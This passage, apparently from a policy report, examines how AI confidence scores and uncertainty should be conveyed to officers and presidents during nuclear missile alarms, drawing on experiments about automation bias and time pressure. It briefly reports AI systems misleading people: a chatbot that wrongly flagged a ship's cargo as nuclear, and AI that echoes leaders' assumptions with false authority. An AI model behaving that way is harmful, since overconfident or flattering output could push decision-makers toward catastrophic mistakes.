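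An officer could try to meet this requirement by waiting until the evidence is clear, but missile flight times may not allow it. The officer could also make the report sound clear by leaving out doubts, which takes no extra time. If superiors judge warning officers by whether their reports are unambiguous, some officers will probably leave out doubts without meaning to mislead anyone.

The requirement would work better if it applied to the message instead of the evidence. The message "One satellite reports one launch. Radar can't confirm it for three minutes. We put the chance of an attack at 5%" has only one reasonable interpretation, although the evidence has several. To encourage honest reporting, the instruction could specify that a clear statement of doubt counts as unambiguous.

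The format of a report affects whether doubts are passed on. When regional forces need a warning, the first spoken report follows a script that covers who is reporting, whether there are one or several launches, the country they came from and, if required, the areas at risk. The script has no line for confidence. A warning centre follows up with a summary, which should give a worst case and point out any information the centre knows to be false. Pointing out false information helps with known errors, but not with reports that are doubtful and have not been proven false.

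Performance measures could similarly discourage attention to doubt. Censors have removed the ten measures that the instruction uses to evaluate regional warning, but Hayes's examples of what they cover mostly concern speed, such as how long messages take to reach users. None of the examples concerns whether officers' stated confidence matched how often they were right.

### What recent workshops recommend

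The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) summarises a workshop with 30 participants from government, universities and policy groups. They worried less about AI outputs that people can check without time pressure than about outputs meant for rapid decisions that nobody can check. By that standard, a confidence score is fairly safe when an analyst has a week to review it, and among the riskiest outputs when it reaches a commander during an attack warning.

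The participants knew of no agreed American guidance or metrics for judging proposals to add AI to nuclear command systems. The report recommends comparing AI with simpler alternatives. Two changes made after the June 1980 alarms are good examples, and neither required software to estimate its own confidence. NORAD installed a display of its outgoing messages, and SAC's duty officer began checking direct sensor data.

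Another recommendation is to distinguish human controls from machine inputs. In a missile conference, this could mean saying whether a grade is the commander's own judgement, a converted model score or a mixture. Without this, a president might count the software's score and the commander's "high confidence" as two separate reasons to believe a warning, when the commander had relied on the score.

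More than 60 people attended a second workshop in February 2026. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists policy options that the organisers drew from it, though individual participants didn't necessarily endorse them. The organisers want evaluators to test for false alarms, deliberate manipulation and changes in a model's performance over time, and to test people and software together in realistic conditions. They also propose "firebreaks", which would require a new review, new tests and fresh authorisation before a tool introduced for a supporting task could be used for a more sensitive one. A firebreak could stop a confidence score shown to an analyst from gradually becoming the trigger for a bomber alert.

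These are informed opinions, not experimental results, and neither report recommends a particular scale or wording for confidence. Participants in the 2025 workshop broadly agreed that more psychological research was needed on how people react to how information is framed and presented, with or without AI.

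## How people use confidence displays from machines

Before passing a machine's confidence up the chain of command, an officer has to decide how far to rely on it. Designers add confidence displays to encourage appropriate reliance, which means following a machine's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

People may rely on a machine too much (automation bias) or reject advice they should have followed (algorithm aversion). In automation bias, they may act on the machine's wrong advice (an error of commission) or fail to act because it gave no alert (an error of omission). *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives an example of algorithm aversion from 1988, when the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme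 stress, rejected this and relied on their own wrong judgement.

### Why more trust can lead to worse decisions

Suppose software classifies 100 hot spots and gets 80 of them right. One officer accepts every answer and also gets 80 right. A second officer overrules the software 14 times. The software was wrong in ten of those cases and right in four, so this officer gets 86 right. The first officer would presumably report more trust in the software on a questionnaire, but the second makes better decisions.

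Trusting the software less helps only if the officer doubts it in the cases where it is wrong. If the second officer had picked the 14 cases at random, only about three would have been software errors, and the officer would have got about 72 right.

A confidence score for each case can help with this if the software's wrong answers tend to have lower scores than its right ones. The software's overall reliability figure is no help because it is the same for all 100 cases.

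### Early experiments with pilots and soldiers

In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) had 30 instructor pilots each fly 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with help from a neural network that detected icing and advised on how to handle it. Ice can make an aircraft stall, and ice on the wings requires a different response from ice on the tail. Half of the pilots knew only how reliable the system was overall, while the other half saw its current confidence on a display that kept updating.

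The pilots who saw the system's updated confidence had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing. If their first response to the ice didn't work, they were more likely to reverse it. They also estimated the system's accuracy more precisely.

This is fairly strong evidence that such a display can improve decisions as well as trust, because the researchers counted stalls instead of just asking pilots how they felt. But both groups had some information about reliability, so the experiment doesn't show how either would compare with pilots who had none. The pilots could also tell from the aircraft's behaviour whether they had made a mistake, and still had a chance to correct it, whereas a president can't take back a nuclear launch.

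*Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009) summarises three Canadian experiments on aids that help soldiers avoid shooting their own side. In a typical system, a device on the rifle sends a signal, and equipment on a friendly soldier's helmet replies. A reply is good evidence that the target is a friend, but the lack of a reply could mean the target is an enemy or a friend whose equipment has failed.

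Even an accurate reliability figure is hard to use here. Suppose that one friend in five fails to reply and that enemies never reply. If half the people a soldier meets are friends, someone who doesn't reply has about an 83% chance of being an enemy. If nine in ten are friends, the chance is only about 36%. The soldier therefore needs to know the base rate as well as the device's reliability, as does a leader judging an alarm.

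Bryant reports that people's trust in these aids guided how they used them, even though it didn't necessarily match how reliable the aids were. In the third experiment, a graphic that degraded to show reliability increased participants' sensitivity, presumably their ability to tell friends from enemies. People also relied on the aid more appropriately when the reliability information was part of the main display instead of separate from it. A missile-warning display could similarly draw doubtful tracks faintly.

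People also seem to consider the source of the advice. Spain and Bliss (2009), in *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, asked 41 people to look for targets with help from an imperfect aid. They varied whether the aid was an "expert" or a "novice" and whether its confidence was 75%, 50% or 25%. Participants were more willing to comply when the aid was an expert and its confidence was high. A leader might want to know how well the software has performed in tests, as well as its confidence in a given alarm.

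### The West Point experiment

The most relevant recent experiment varied only the quality of the adviser. Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public in nine countries. The cadets took part in May 2025. The researchers drew the public sample from a larger 2022 survey, selecting people aged 25 or under who had attended university.

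All participants classified aircraft as friendly or hostile from the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five untimed practice rounds with feedback, they had either 10 or 7 seconds to classify each of ten aircraft. In the five harder rounds, one of the three features was completely hidden.

After giving a first answer, participants usually received advice from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could then change their answer. The "high-confidence" adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" for these conditions, while the "low-confidence" adviser was still being tested and trained. "Confidence" therefore described how well tested the adviser was, and participants never saw a probability that a particular identification was right.

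| Share of answers changed | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| High-confidence adviser | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Low-confidence adviser | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| AI adviser | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| Human adviser | 6.1% | 11.1% |
| All rounds with advice, from the summary statistics | 14% | 23% |

Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in training, whereas the public barely distinguished between them. Neither group clearly distinguished AI advisers from human ones.

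The last row doesn't seem to fit the others, since an overall rate can't be higher than the rates for all the groups that make it up. Kahn and colleagues don't explain this, but the high- and low-confidence rates add up to 23.1% for the public and 13.1% for the cadets, close to the overall figures. The most likely explanation is that they divided the changes in each condition by the number of rounds with any advice, instead of the number in that condition. If so, the true rates are about twice as high. Cadets would have changed about 17% of their answers after high-confidence advice and 9% after low-confidence advice, and the public about 23% after either kind. The comparison between cadets and the public would stay the same.

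Kahn and colleagues interpret the cadets' behaviour as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Preferring a well-tested adviser is sensible in real life, but the researchers randomised whether the advice was right separately from the confidence label, so the well-tested advisers in this experiment were no more accurate than the others. The cadets' preference for them can't have improved their answers, and the experiment can't show whether they would respond well to a label that did predict accuracy.

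People's responses to wrong advice are better evidence. In the easier rounds, where they could check the AI's answer against the picture, the public switched to a wrong answer in 9.0% of rounds with AI advice and the cadets in 3.9%. Skill may explain some of this gap. The public got only 52% of the practice rounds right, about what guessing would achieve, while the cadets got 77% right, and someone who is guessing has good reason to accept advice. But after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, age, sex, trust in AI and knowledge of it, the public still had an 18.2% chance of following the AI when it was wrong, compared with 8.3% for the cadets.

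Lower trust in AI doesn't explain why the cadets resisted wrong advice. They scored slightly higher than the public on a general measure of trust (0.61 against 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1), although they were less likely to think that AI is more accurate than people.

Another of the study's findings looks much weaker. The study reports that both groups showed algorithm aversion in about 45% of rounds, far more often than they followed wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues say they looked only at rounds in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer, but their analysis seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed. They count 1,592 rounds for the public, which is close to the expected number of all easier rounds with AI advice (702 people had five easier rounds each, and about 45% of those rounds included AI advice, which gives about 1,580). Someone who was right from the start, and so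 had nothing to change, may have been counted as rejecting correct advice.

The experiment also can't show that West Point's training caused the difference in automation bias, because the cadets were all at an American academy, were mostly men, and answered three years later, after AI tools had become much more common. It tested only errors of commission, but in missile warning the more dangerous error might be one of omission, where officers overlook an attack because the software shows nothing.

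### Confident accusations

People may resist a machine's confidence when it implies that someone has done something wrong. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) asked 373 online participants to judge whether ten short statements about events such as car accidents and operations were true. Half of the statements contained lies. Beside each statement, participants saw a fictitious AI lie detector's judgement marked on a scale from deceptive to truthful, with more confident judgements further from the middle. They then gave their own judgement on a slider. The AI was 89% accurate for half of the participants and 54% accurate for the other half.

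People's answers were further from the accurate AI's when it was more confident, especially when it called a statement deceptive. The researchers had expected the opposite. On a 100-point scale, participants rated the statements that the AI called deceptive about 19 points more truthful than the AI did, and those it called truthful only about 5 points less truthful.

Part of this result comes from the scale itself. If 0 means certainly a lie and 100 means certainly true, someone who ignores the AI and always answers 60 will be 15 points from a hesitant accusation at 45 and 55 points from a confident one at 5. People's answers should also be further from the AI's judgement when it more confidently calls a statement true, but a further analysis found no such increase. So people seem to have resisted confident accusations in particular.

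Loconte and colleagues offer two explanations. People who thought they were better than the AI at spotting lies tended to deviate more from its judgments. People also generally assume others are honest, and may be reluctant to call someone a liar without good reason.

This resistance made participants' judgments worse when the AI was accurate. Given one true statement and one lie, participants who saw the accurate AI would have rated the true one as more truthful about 76% of the time, compared with 90% for the AI alone. With the inaccurate AI, the figures were 57% for participants and 54% for the AI alone, a difference that could be due to chance.

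A machine's warning of an attack is also an accusation, and a leader might be just as reluctant to accept it. Petrov's refusal to pass on the Soviet alarm of 1983 is a famous case. Whether this reluctance helps depends on how often the accusations are true. Half of the statements in the experiment contained lies, so doubting an accurate AI led to mistakes. In a calm period, nearly all alarms are false and the same doubt would usually be right, but in a severe crisis it could lead a leader to dismiss a real attack.

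The study is also only loosely comparable to a nuclear decision. Participants judged strangers' honesty, which most people think they are good at, whereas few leaders would think they could interpret satellite data better than the software.

### When the displayed confidence is wrong

In the lie-detection experiment, Loconte and colleagues assigned the displayed confidence at random, so the accurate AI was as likely to be right when the display showed low confidence as when it showed high confidence. Real displays are rarely that uninformative, but much smaller errors in the displayed confidence can cancel the benefit of showing it.

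Suppose an officer who correctly classifies 80% of objects alone decides to accept the software's answer whenever it displays more than 80% confidence:

| Confidence the software displays | How often the software is right | How often the officer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 90% | 70% | 70% |
| 70% | 90% | 80% |

An overconfident display leaves this officer worse off than having no software. An underconfident one does less harm in this example, because the officer wastes good advice but still performs as well as without the software. In missile warning, underconfidence could be more serious if officers had no good way to assess the object themselves.

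A machine's confidence can also affect how confident people are in themselves. Loconte and colleagues cite earlier experiments that found this effect, including one in which it lasted after people stopped working with the AI. People in the film-trivia experiments likewise became more confident when they could consult an AI that was mostly wrong. An overconfident system could therefore raise a commander's own confidence grade without the commander realising it.

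Users can notice that a display is overconfident only if they find out how often it was right, and even then they need more cases than they might expect. If software displays 90% but is right 70% of the time, it will get about seven of its first ten answers right. Software that really was 90% accurate would get seven or fewer right about 7% of the time, so a user couldn't be sure that anything was wrong. It would get 14 or fewer right out of 20 only about 1% of the time, so the same error rate over 20 cases is stronger evidence of overconfidence.

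Smaller errors in the displayed confidence are harder to spot when that confidence is high. Software that displays 99% but is right 95% of the time makes about three mistakes in 60 cases. Software with 99% accuracy would make three or more only about 2% of the time, so 60 cases would be enough to raise suspicion. At the 1979 rate of 78 possibly threatening detections a year, collecting 60 cases would take about nine months, even if the software displayed 99% for every one and officers recorded every outcome.

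None of those cases would be an attack. A president would have no record at all for judging the scores, and can't be expected to notice an overconfident one during an alarm. Developers and evaluators have to check the scores beforehand and tell officers how often a displayed 99% has been correct.

Long experience with a good system could make people less watchful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently very accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies. Officers might therefore stop checking warning software that had correctly dismissed harmless objects for years.

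Explanations may not solve the problem either. In its solicitation for space-threat software, the Pentagon asks for the system's reasoning along with its confidence scores, which might help an analyst spot a weak argument. But in the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) warns that an explanation can be readable and persuasive without reflecting how the model reached its answer. Such an explanation may give users unjustified confidence. A safer display would link to the evidence, such as the radar track, so that an officer with enough time could check it.

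### Agreement among several AI advisers

A warning centre might guard against one overconfident model by running several and showing all their answers. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested how people respond to such panels in experiments with 348 participants recruited online. Participants predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to meet their partner again. They gave a first answer, read advice with short explanations from one, three or five AIs, and then answered again. Each AI was right on exactly 70% of the test cases.

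People were more accurate with a small panel of AIs than with a single AI, but larger panels did not improve accuracy further. When the AIs largely agreed, people relied on them too much. A single dissenting AI reduced the pressure to conform, while wide disagreement confused people and made them worse at judging which advice to follow.

Agreement among advisers should count for less if they tend to make the same mistakes. If three advisers are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, a unanimous answer is right about 93% of the time. But the AIs in this experiment were variations of one type of model, trained on the same 500 cases, so they probably made some of the same mistakes. The table shows an invented example in which all the advisers get the same one in five cases wrong and their other errors are independent. Each adviser is still right 70% of the time overall.

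| Advice from the panel | Chance that the majority is right, independent errors | Chance that the majority is right, shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 93% | 73% |
| All five agree | 99% | 67% |
| Four of five agree | 93% | Over 99% |

If AI advisers share a blind spot, unanimous advice from five is less reliable than unanimous advice from three. Cases that fool every adviser always produce a unanimous wrong answer, while on other cases a larger panel is more likely to include a dissenter. A four-to-one vote is also more reliable than a five-to-zero vote, because the dissent shows that the case doesn't fool every adviser. Real models would rarely share errors this neatly, but the example shows why a display that reads "5 of 5 models agree: attack" could be dangerously persuasive.

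People tend to rely too heavily on consensus, so a warning centre probably shouldn't show leaders how many models agree. Its staff could instead work out beforehand how often the models have been wrong together, and give leaders one combined probability that accounts for this. If the models disagree, the centre's officers need to see that and find out why, but five conflicting answers may only confuse a president with ten minutes to decide.

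Tsuchiya and Baba also varied how human the AIs seemed. A more human presentation made the advice seem more useful in some tasks, but on average it didn't increase the pressure to conform or change people's performance.

### How far the participants resemble senior leaders

None of these experiments involved a head of government, and most are more relevant to the officers who watch the screens, because they see many cases, work directly with the software and can train with it. A president would probably hear about a machine's confidence second-hand, during the first real alarm of their time in office.

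Kahn and colleagues give reasonable grounds for studying cadets. The Army draws many of its senior leaders from West Point, and cadets have military training and some instruction in AI. But they were about 23 years old on average, while a general has decades of experience, which could bring better judgement or more stubborn habits. Participation was also voluntary, and 45% of the 529 cadets invited completed the survey in return for a tiny amount of course credit.

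The public sample is also a poor guide to how a president would respond. A president is a civilian and may have no more training in AI than the sample had, but its members were aged 25 or under, were mostly guessing at an unfamiliar task, and had no advisers to consult. If presidents did respond as the sample did, it would hardly matter whether they heard that a system was well tested or still in development. The instructor pilots were the only clear experts in these studies, and they were working in their own field.

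The tasks in these studies, like the participants, differ from those in nuclear warning. In the West Point study, the advice was wrong about half the time, and half of the statements in the lie-detection study contained lies. Real attacks are so rare that an officer may never see one, and experiments on visual search have generally found that people miss more targets when targets are rare. The stakes were also negligible. Participants in the lie-detection study received £1.80 whether or not their answers were right.

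For these reasons, the percentages in these studies shouldn't be used to predict how often a leader would follow a wrong warning. Comparisons between displays are more likely to carry over, because they depend less on how skilled or motivated the participants were. Friedman and colleagues' work on numbers and words offers some support for this, since security officials and members of the public mostly responded to the change of format in the same direction. But in the West Point study, the confidence label affected cadets and the public differently, so even comparisons may not hold for senior officers. Repeating that experiment with mid- and late-career officers, as Kahn and colleagues recommend, would be an inexpensive way to find out, at least for the people who brief the president.

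## Reading uncertainty under time pressure

Most volunteers in the experiments on words, percentages and ranges could take as long as they liked to answer. A president would have only minutes, and would spend some of them hearing the options for retaliation. A deadline probably changes how people understand a statement of uncertainty, but researchers have measured some of the likely changes much better than others.

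| What a deadline may do | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| People drop secondary information | Measured for everyday choices, inferred for warnings |
| The first figure anchors their judgement | Measured in laboratory studies, inferred for warnings |
| They ignore qualifiers, such as "if the sensors are independent" | Mostly inferred |
| They defer to the machine, or stop consulting it | Measured, with results that seem to conflict |

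### Fewer facts and a stronger first figure

Since the 1970s, experiments on shopping choices and gambles have generally found that people in a hurry use less information and give more weight to the bad news in it. In a missile alarm, the bad news is that sensors have detected a launch, and the reasons to doubt that it is an attack are easier to overlook. Sharon Weiner, a political scientist who studies nuclear decisions, told Scientific American that people under strain forget what they had told themselves to remember.

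The choice of format may also matter more when time is short. *Evaluating the impact of visualization of wildfire hazard upon decision-making under uncertainty* describes three experiments in which 180 people made decisions about wildfires using one of five kinds of map or a text version. When participants had time to concentrate, the format made little difference. Under time pressure, they did best with a map in a simple spectrum of colours rather than the more carefully designed ones. A format that works well in an unhurried test may therefore work poorly in an emergency.

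Leaving out uncertainty to simplify the information is risky. Korporaal, Ruginski and Fabrikant (2020) warn in *Effects of Uncertainty Visualization on Map-Based Decision Making Under Time Pressure* that people who don't know about a map's uncertainties may make dangerous decisions. They add that very few earlier studies on showing uncertainty had limited the time for a decision.

Anchoring means starting from one figure, often the first one offered, and adjusting too little away from it. In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi and colleagues (2022) cite studies in which time pressure and mental load contributed to anchoring. They also ran two online studies on AI advice. In the first, they varied how long people had, to see how time affected their ability to move away from the AI's answer. They used the results to design a way of dividing limited time among cases, which they tested in the second.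 A warning centre could similarly give officers more time for doubtful objects than for clear ones, but a president has only one case and no spare time to divide.

In the invented North Pacific alert, the software's score was 0.97 and the analysts put the chance of an attack at 5%. Suppose a president hears "97 percent" first and takes it for the chance of an attack. On then hearing the 5%, the president adjusts only four-fifths of the way towards it and ends up at about 23%, more than four times the analysts' estimate. An officer can avoid this by giving the probability of an attack first and leaving out the model score unless somebody asks for it.

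Qualifiers cause a different problem, because a listener may hear them all and still not have time to use them. In the earlier example of two sensors that both sound an alarm in a calm period, the probability of an attack was 90% if their errors were independent, but only 0.9% if one in ten of the first sensor's false alarms also occurred in the second. An officer who says "90 percent, if the sensors are independent" is telling the truth, but a hurried president may remember only the 90%.

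For a more careful president, who thinks the sensors are as likely to be independent as not, the correct answer is about 2%. Such a president might instead average the answers for the two cases and get about 45%. That is too high because joint false alarms are a thousand times more common if the sensors share faults in this way, so two alarms in a calm period are strong evidence that they do. Staff can do the calculation beforehand and report the 2%, since nobody should have to work it out during a phone call.

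### Following the machine or ignoring it

Accepting the software's answer saves time, but so does not reading it, so a deadline could push people either way.

*How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration* (Cao, Gomez and Huang, 2023) separated the time people had to study a problem from the time they had to make a final decision. People were more likely to follow the AI's suggestion when they had longer to make the final decision. The effect of study time depended on the task. People tended to keep their initial answers.

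Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, gave people logic puzzles. Some participants saw the AI's recommendation from the start, and others saw it only after giving their own answer. Under time pressure, people were significantly faster with the early recommendation, and in some comparisons they were just as accurate. When the recommendation came late, time pressure seemed to make people overrely on the AI slightly more often, although this effect was marginal.

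A shorter final phase reduced people's use of the AI in one experiment, while a deadline may have increased overreliance in the other. This difference is probably due in part to what the researchers measured. Cao and colleagues' result is about following the AI's suggestions in general, whereas overreliance means following the AI when it is wrong. The timing of the pressure also matters. Someone who has already settled on an answer needs time to reconsider it, so a short final phase makes them more likely to keep it, while someone who had no time to form an answer may simply take the AI's. Swaroop and colleagues suspect that their result depended on how much pressure people felt in each phase.

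If this explanation is right, a deadline would affect officers and presidents differently. Duty officers may have formed a view from the sensor data before they see a model's output, and with seconds left they would probably keep that view. A president who joins the conference late has not yet formed a view of the data and may adopt whichever assessment comes first.

People also differ a lot in how they use each kind of help, and in the logic puzzles a key predictor was how prone they were to overreliance. A warning centre could test its officers for this during training, but presidents don't take such tests.

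Deadlines can also combine with other kinds of pressure in ways that are hard to predict. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, varied pay and time limits for people using AI advice to identify spam reviews, and found complex interactions. This is a reason to be cautious about applying any of these results to a missile alarm, where time is short and the stakes are enormous.

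An AI can also reinforce a person's mistake by making the same one. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2025), a study of AI in pathology, examines this effect, known as "false confirmation". The researchers thought time pressure might make it worse, but in their experiment time pressure appeared to weaken it. A president who already feared an attack would face this danger if the software falsely reported one.

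### The cost of checking

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, use a simple model to show why even a perfectly rational person might accept advice that is worse than their own judgement. Let a right answer earn $\gamma$ and a wrong one cost $\beta$, and let working out the answer oneself cost $\lambda$ in time and effort. If the AI is right with probability $P_{AI}$ and the person with probability $P_H$, accepting the AI's answer pays when:

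$$P_{AI}\ge P_H-\frac{\lambda}{\gamma+\beta}$$

Suppose an officer who is right 80% of the time gains one point for a right answer and loses one for a wrong answer. If the officer also loses 0.2 points for checking the software's answer, they should accept it without checking whenever the software's confidence is at least 70%. If a deadline triples the penalty for checking to 0.6 points, they should accept any answer with at least 50% confidence.

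When the main drawback of checking is the effort, the gap shrinks as the stakes rise, because the effort matters less by comparison. In a missile alarm, the main drawback is the loss of options. If bombers are still on the ground when real missiles arrive, the bombers are lost because of the delay. This loss matters more as the stakes rise, so the gap may not shrink at all, even for a president facing the risk of nuclear war.

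Holstein and colleagues tested whether pay could reduce overreliance on AI by giving 180 people five minutes to identify the objects in 30 distorted photographs. Participants saw the AI's answer with its confidence labelled "very low", "low", "high" or "very high". They could accept this answer or work out their own on another screen. A third received the same payment for every right answer. Another third received a lower basic payment plus a bonus for each right answer they worked out themselves. For the rest, the bonus was larger but applied only when the AI's confidence was low.

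| | Same pay for all right answers | Bonus on every photograph | Bonus when AI confidence was low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |
| AI answers accepted without trying | 51% | 13% | 20% |
| Right answers, all photographs | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Right answers, photographs on which people usually beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |

The targeted bonus led people to do more of their own work where it was most useful, but they completed fewer photographs. When every photograph carried a bonus, many people went to the second screen and still gave the AI's answer, apparently just to collect the money.

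Every participant had the same five minutes and the same four confidence labels, so the experiment can't show the effect of a deadline or a different format. The results do hint that people under time pressure can still be selective about when they accept an AI's answer. Participants on ordinary pay accepted it for 73% of the photographs on which the AI usually did better than people, and for only 22% of those on which people usually did better. But they could see the photographs as well as the labels, so they may have been reacting to answers that looked wrong rather than to the labels.

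A commander who praises speed and never asks who checked the sensors gives officers an incentive to accept the software's answer, much as a bonus for each alarm would.

### A simulated president

Weiner and Moritz Kütt, a researcher at a peace research institute in Hamburg, have built a virtual-reality simulation, the Nuclear Biscuit, that may be the closest public approximation to a president's position. Participants are sworn in as president and then learn that early-warning systems have detected missiles on course for the United States. QR Code Press' *New virtual reality simulation takes you into the US nuclear bunker* gives the number as 299, all from Russia. Participants have 15 minutes to decide how to respond.

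In *'15 minutes to save the world'*, the journalist Borger (2021) describes taking part in a simulation of a nuclear decision. His three options, set out on three sheets of paper, would have killed between 5 million and 45 million people. He found it hard to focus on the details because people were shouting at him through an earpiece and from the screens in front of him.

The researchers collected data between September and December 2021 from Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington, according to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, a partner in the project. They also showed the simulation to members of Congress and their staff. In *Testing the Assumptions of Decision Making in a Nuclear Crisis*, Weiner (2024) describes the research as one experiment and two controlled observations, and concludes that the results cast doubt on how fully any president would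 meet the basic expectations of rational decision-making.

Princeton's description of the project doesn't give the number of participants who launched. It also doesn't mention any comparison between words, percentages and ranges, so the simulation apparently did not vary the way it expressed uncertainty. Without a stated probability of attack, participants would have had nothing to weigh against the harm of a mistaken launch. The size of the attack may have made it seem convincing, although the false alarm of November 1979 also showed more than 200 missiles.

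The list of options may also have influenced the participants. Borger thought of the option that would kill 5 million people as the most moderate one, but it was moderate only compared with the others. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), an article on the psychology of nuclear strategy, describes a related effect. People who would be appalled by a nuclear strike that killed thousands of civilians may accept it as a "lesser evil" when the alternative is an attack that kills millions. A participant could fully understand a 5% chance of attack and still choose badly from such a list. It is also far easier to decide to launch missiles in a simulation than in reality.

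Weiner and Kütt's data collection *Nuclear Biscuit* (2025) contains transcripts of what participants did and of interviews with them afterwards. Other researchers could use these to find out how often participants asked how certain the warning was, and whether the answer affected their choice.

### Too many figures or too few

Borger struggled with three sheets of paper and some shouting, and AI could give a real president far more to take in. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, an analysis for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Slovic and Lin (2026) argue that current AI systems could help to start a war without recommending a strike. They say these systems could amplify people's cognitive blind spots, speed up escalation and overwhelm decision-makers with information during a crisis.

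The part about information seems plausible. In a 2026 solicitation for space-threat software, the Pentagon asked for results within five seconds of new data. If new data kept arriving at that rate, the software could produce 36 confidence figures in three minutes. Nobody could discuss them all on a call, so an aide might have to choose which to relay.

But frequent updates can help. The pilots whose display kept updating the system's confidence had fewer icing stalls than those who knew only its overall reliability. They were experienced, could see the display, and were flying the aircraft themselves. A warning officer at a screen is in a fairly similar position, so the same stream of figures could help the officer. It could overwhelm a president, who is not in that position.

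One remedy for overload is to combine everything into a single probability, but this has critics. Head Topics' *AI Chatbot Error Nearly Sparked US-China Military Standoff Over Ship* summarises an essay that revisits the debate about bin Laden's compound and describes a hypothetical AI system that turns the advisers' views into a 63.7% chance that he was there. This figure would look more precise than the advisers' estimates while hiding their disagreement and the assumptions behind it.

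The ".7" is useless, and saying it over the phone takes time. A rounded figure with the main reason for doubt takes about five seconds to say: "About 60 percent. The main doubt is whether we've identified the right man."

Speed can also leave no time to find a mistake. In the essay's main example, a military analyst's chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials. American aircraft were reportedly already on their way to intercept the ship when someone caught the error.

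In *What Happens When AI Is the President’s Advisor?*, Yarhi-Milo (2026) warns that AI may repeat leaders' own assumptions back to them "with the authority of objective analysis". A leader who asks a chatbot for evidence of a Russian attack will probably get some. Asking what else might explain the data takes longer, and people are less likely to do it under a deadline. A warning centre could partly avoid this problem by setting the questions in advance, so that the software always reports the leading innocent explanation too.

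### A briefing by telephone

No public experiment appears to have compared ways of communicating uncertainty to national leaders, on a screen or over the phone, under the deadline of a nuclear decision. Any advice on how to do this is therefore inferred from other tasks.

People speak at roughly 150 words a minute. An officer who wanted to pass on everything about the North Pacific alert might say:

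"Two sensors confirm a single missile launch in the North Pacific. The software rates it 97 percent likely to be a missile, but its training data included few rockets of this type. There is no crisis. One source reported a week ago that a test was planned for tonight, but we haven't reached their government. We put the chance of an attack at 5 percent, with low confidence in that figure."

This takes almost half a minute. If the president has 20 minutes, that is about 2% of the time available, which seems well worth it. If a submarine-launched missile leaves three minutes, it is about 16%. The order is also bad, because the president hears 97% first and has to wait until the end for the figure that matters. A shorter version could be:

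"There is about a 5 percent chance that this is an attack. It's one missile, probably a test. Radar will show us in two minutes where it lands."

This takes about 11 seconds. It gives the probability of an attack first and includes what waiting would achieve. But it leaves out how weak the evidence of a test is, and a president can't ask about a doubt nobody has mentioned. Adding "our evidence for a test is thin" takes another three seconds, which seems worthwhile because the president might otherwise stand everyone down before the radar results arrive. The briefer can leave out the software's training data unless the president asks about it.

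A listener can't look back at a spoken number, so an aide should write it down where the president can see it. On a bad line, "fifteen" can sound like "fifty", so radio operators often say the digits separately, as in "one five percent". "Unlikely" can also become "likely" if the first syllable drops out. Having the listener repeat the estimate takes two or three seconds and would catch most errors of both kinds.

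Listeners also judge confidence from a speaker's voice. An officer who says "5 percent" shakily may alarm a president more than one who says "20 percent" calmly, though neither intends this. Rehearsing with a fixed script would probably reduce this effect, and would also show commanders how long each line takes and which ones listeners forget.

Updates are harder to communicate. If the radar detects nothing in the earlier crisis example, the probability of an attack falls from 90% to about a third. An officer who says only "one in three" may leave the president wondering whether this replaces the 90% or is someone else's opinion. Repeating the old figure makes the change clear but could also anchor the president to it more strongly. The officer could avoid repeating it by saying, "The radar shows nothing. Our new estimate is one in three, and it replaces the last one," which takes about seven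 seconds.
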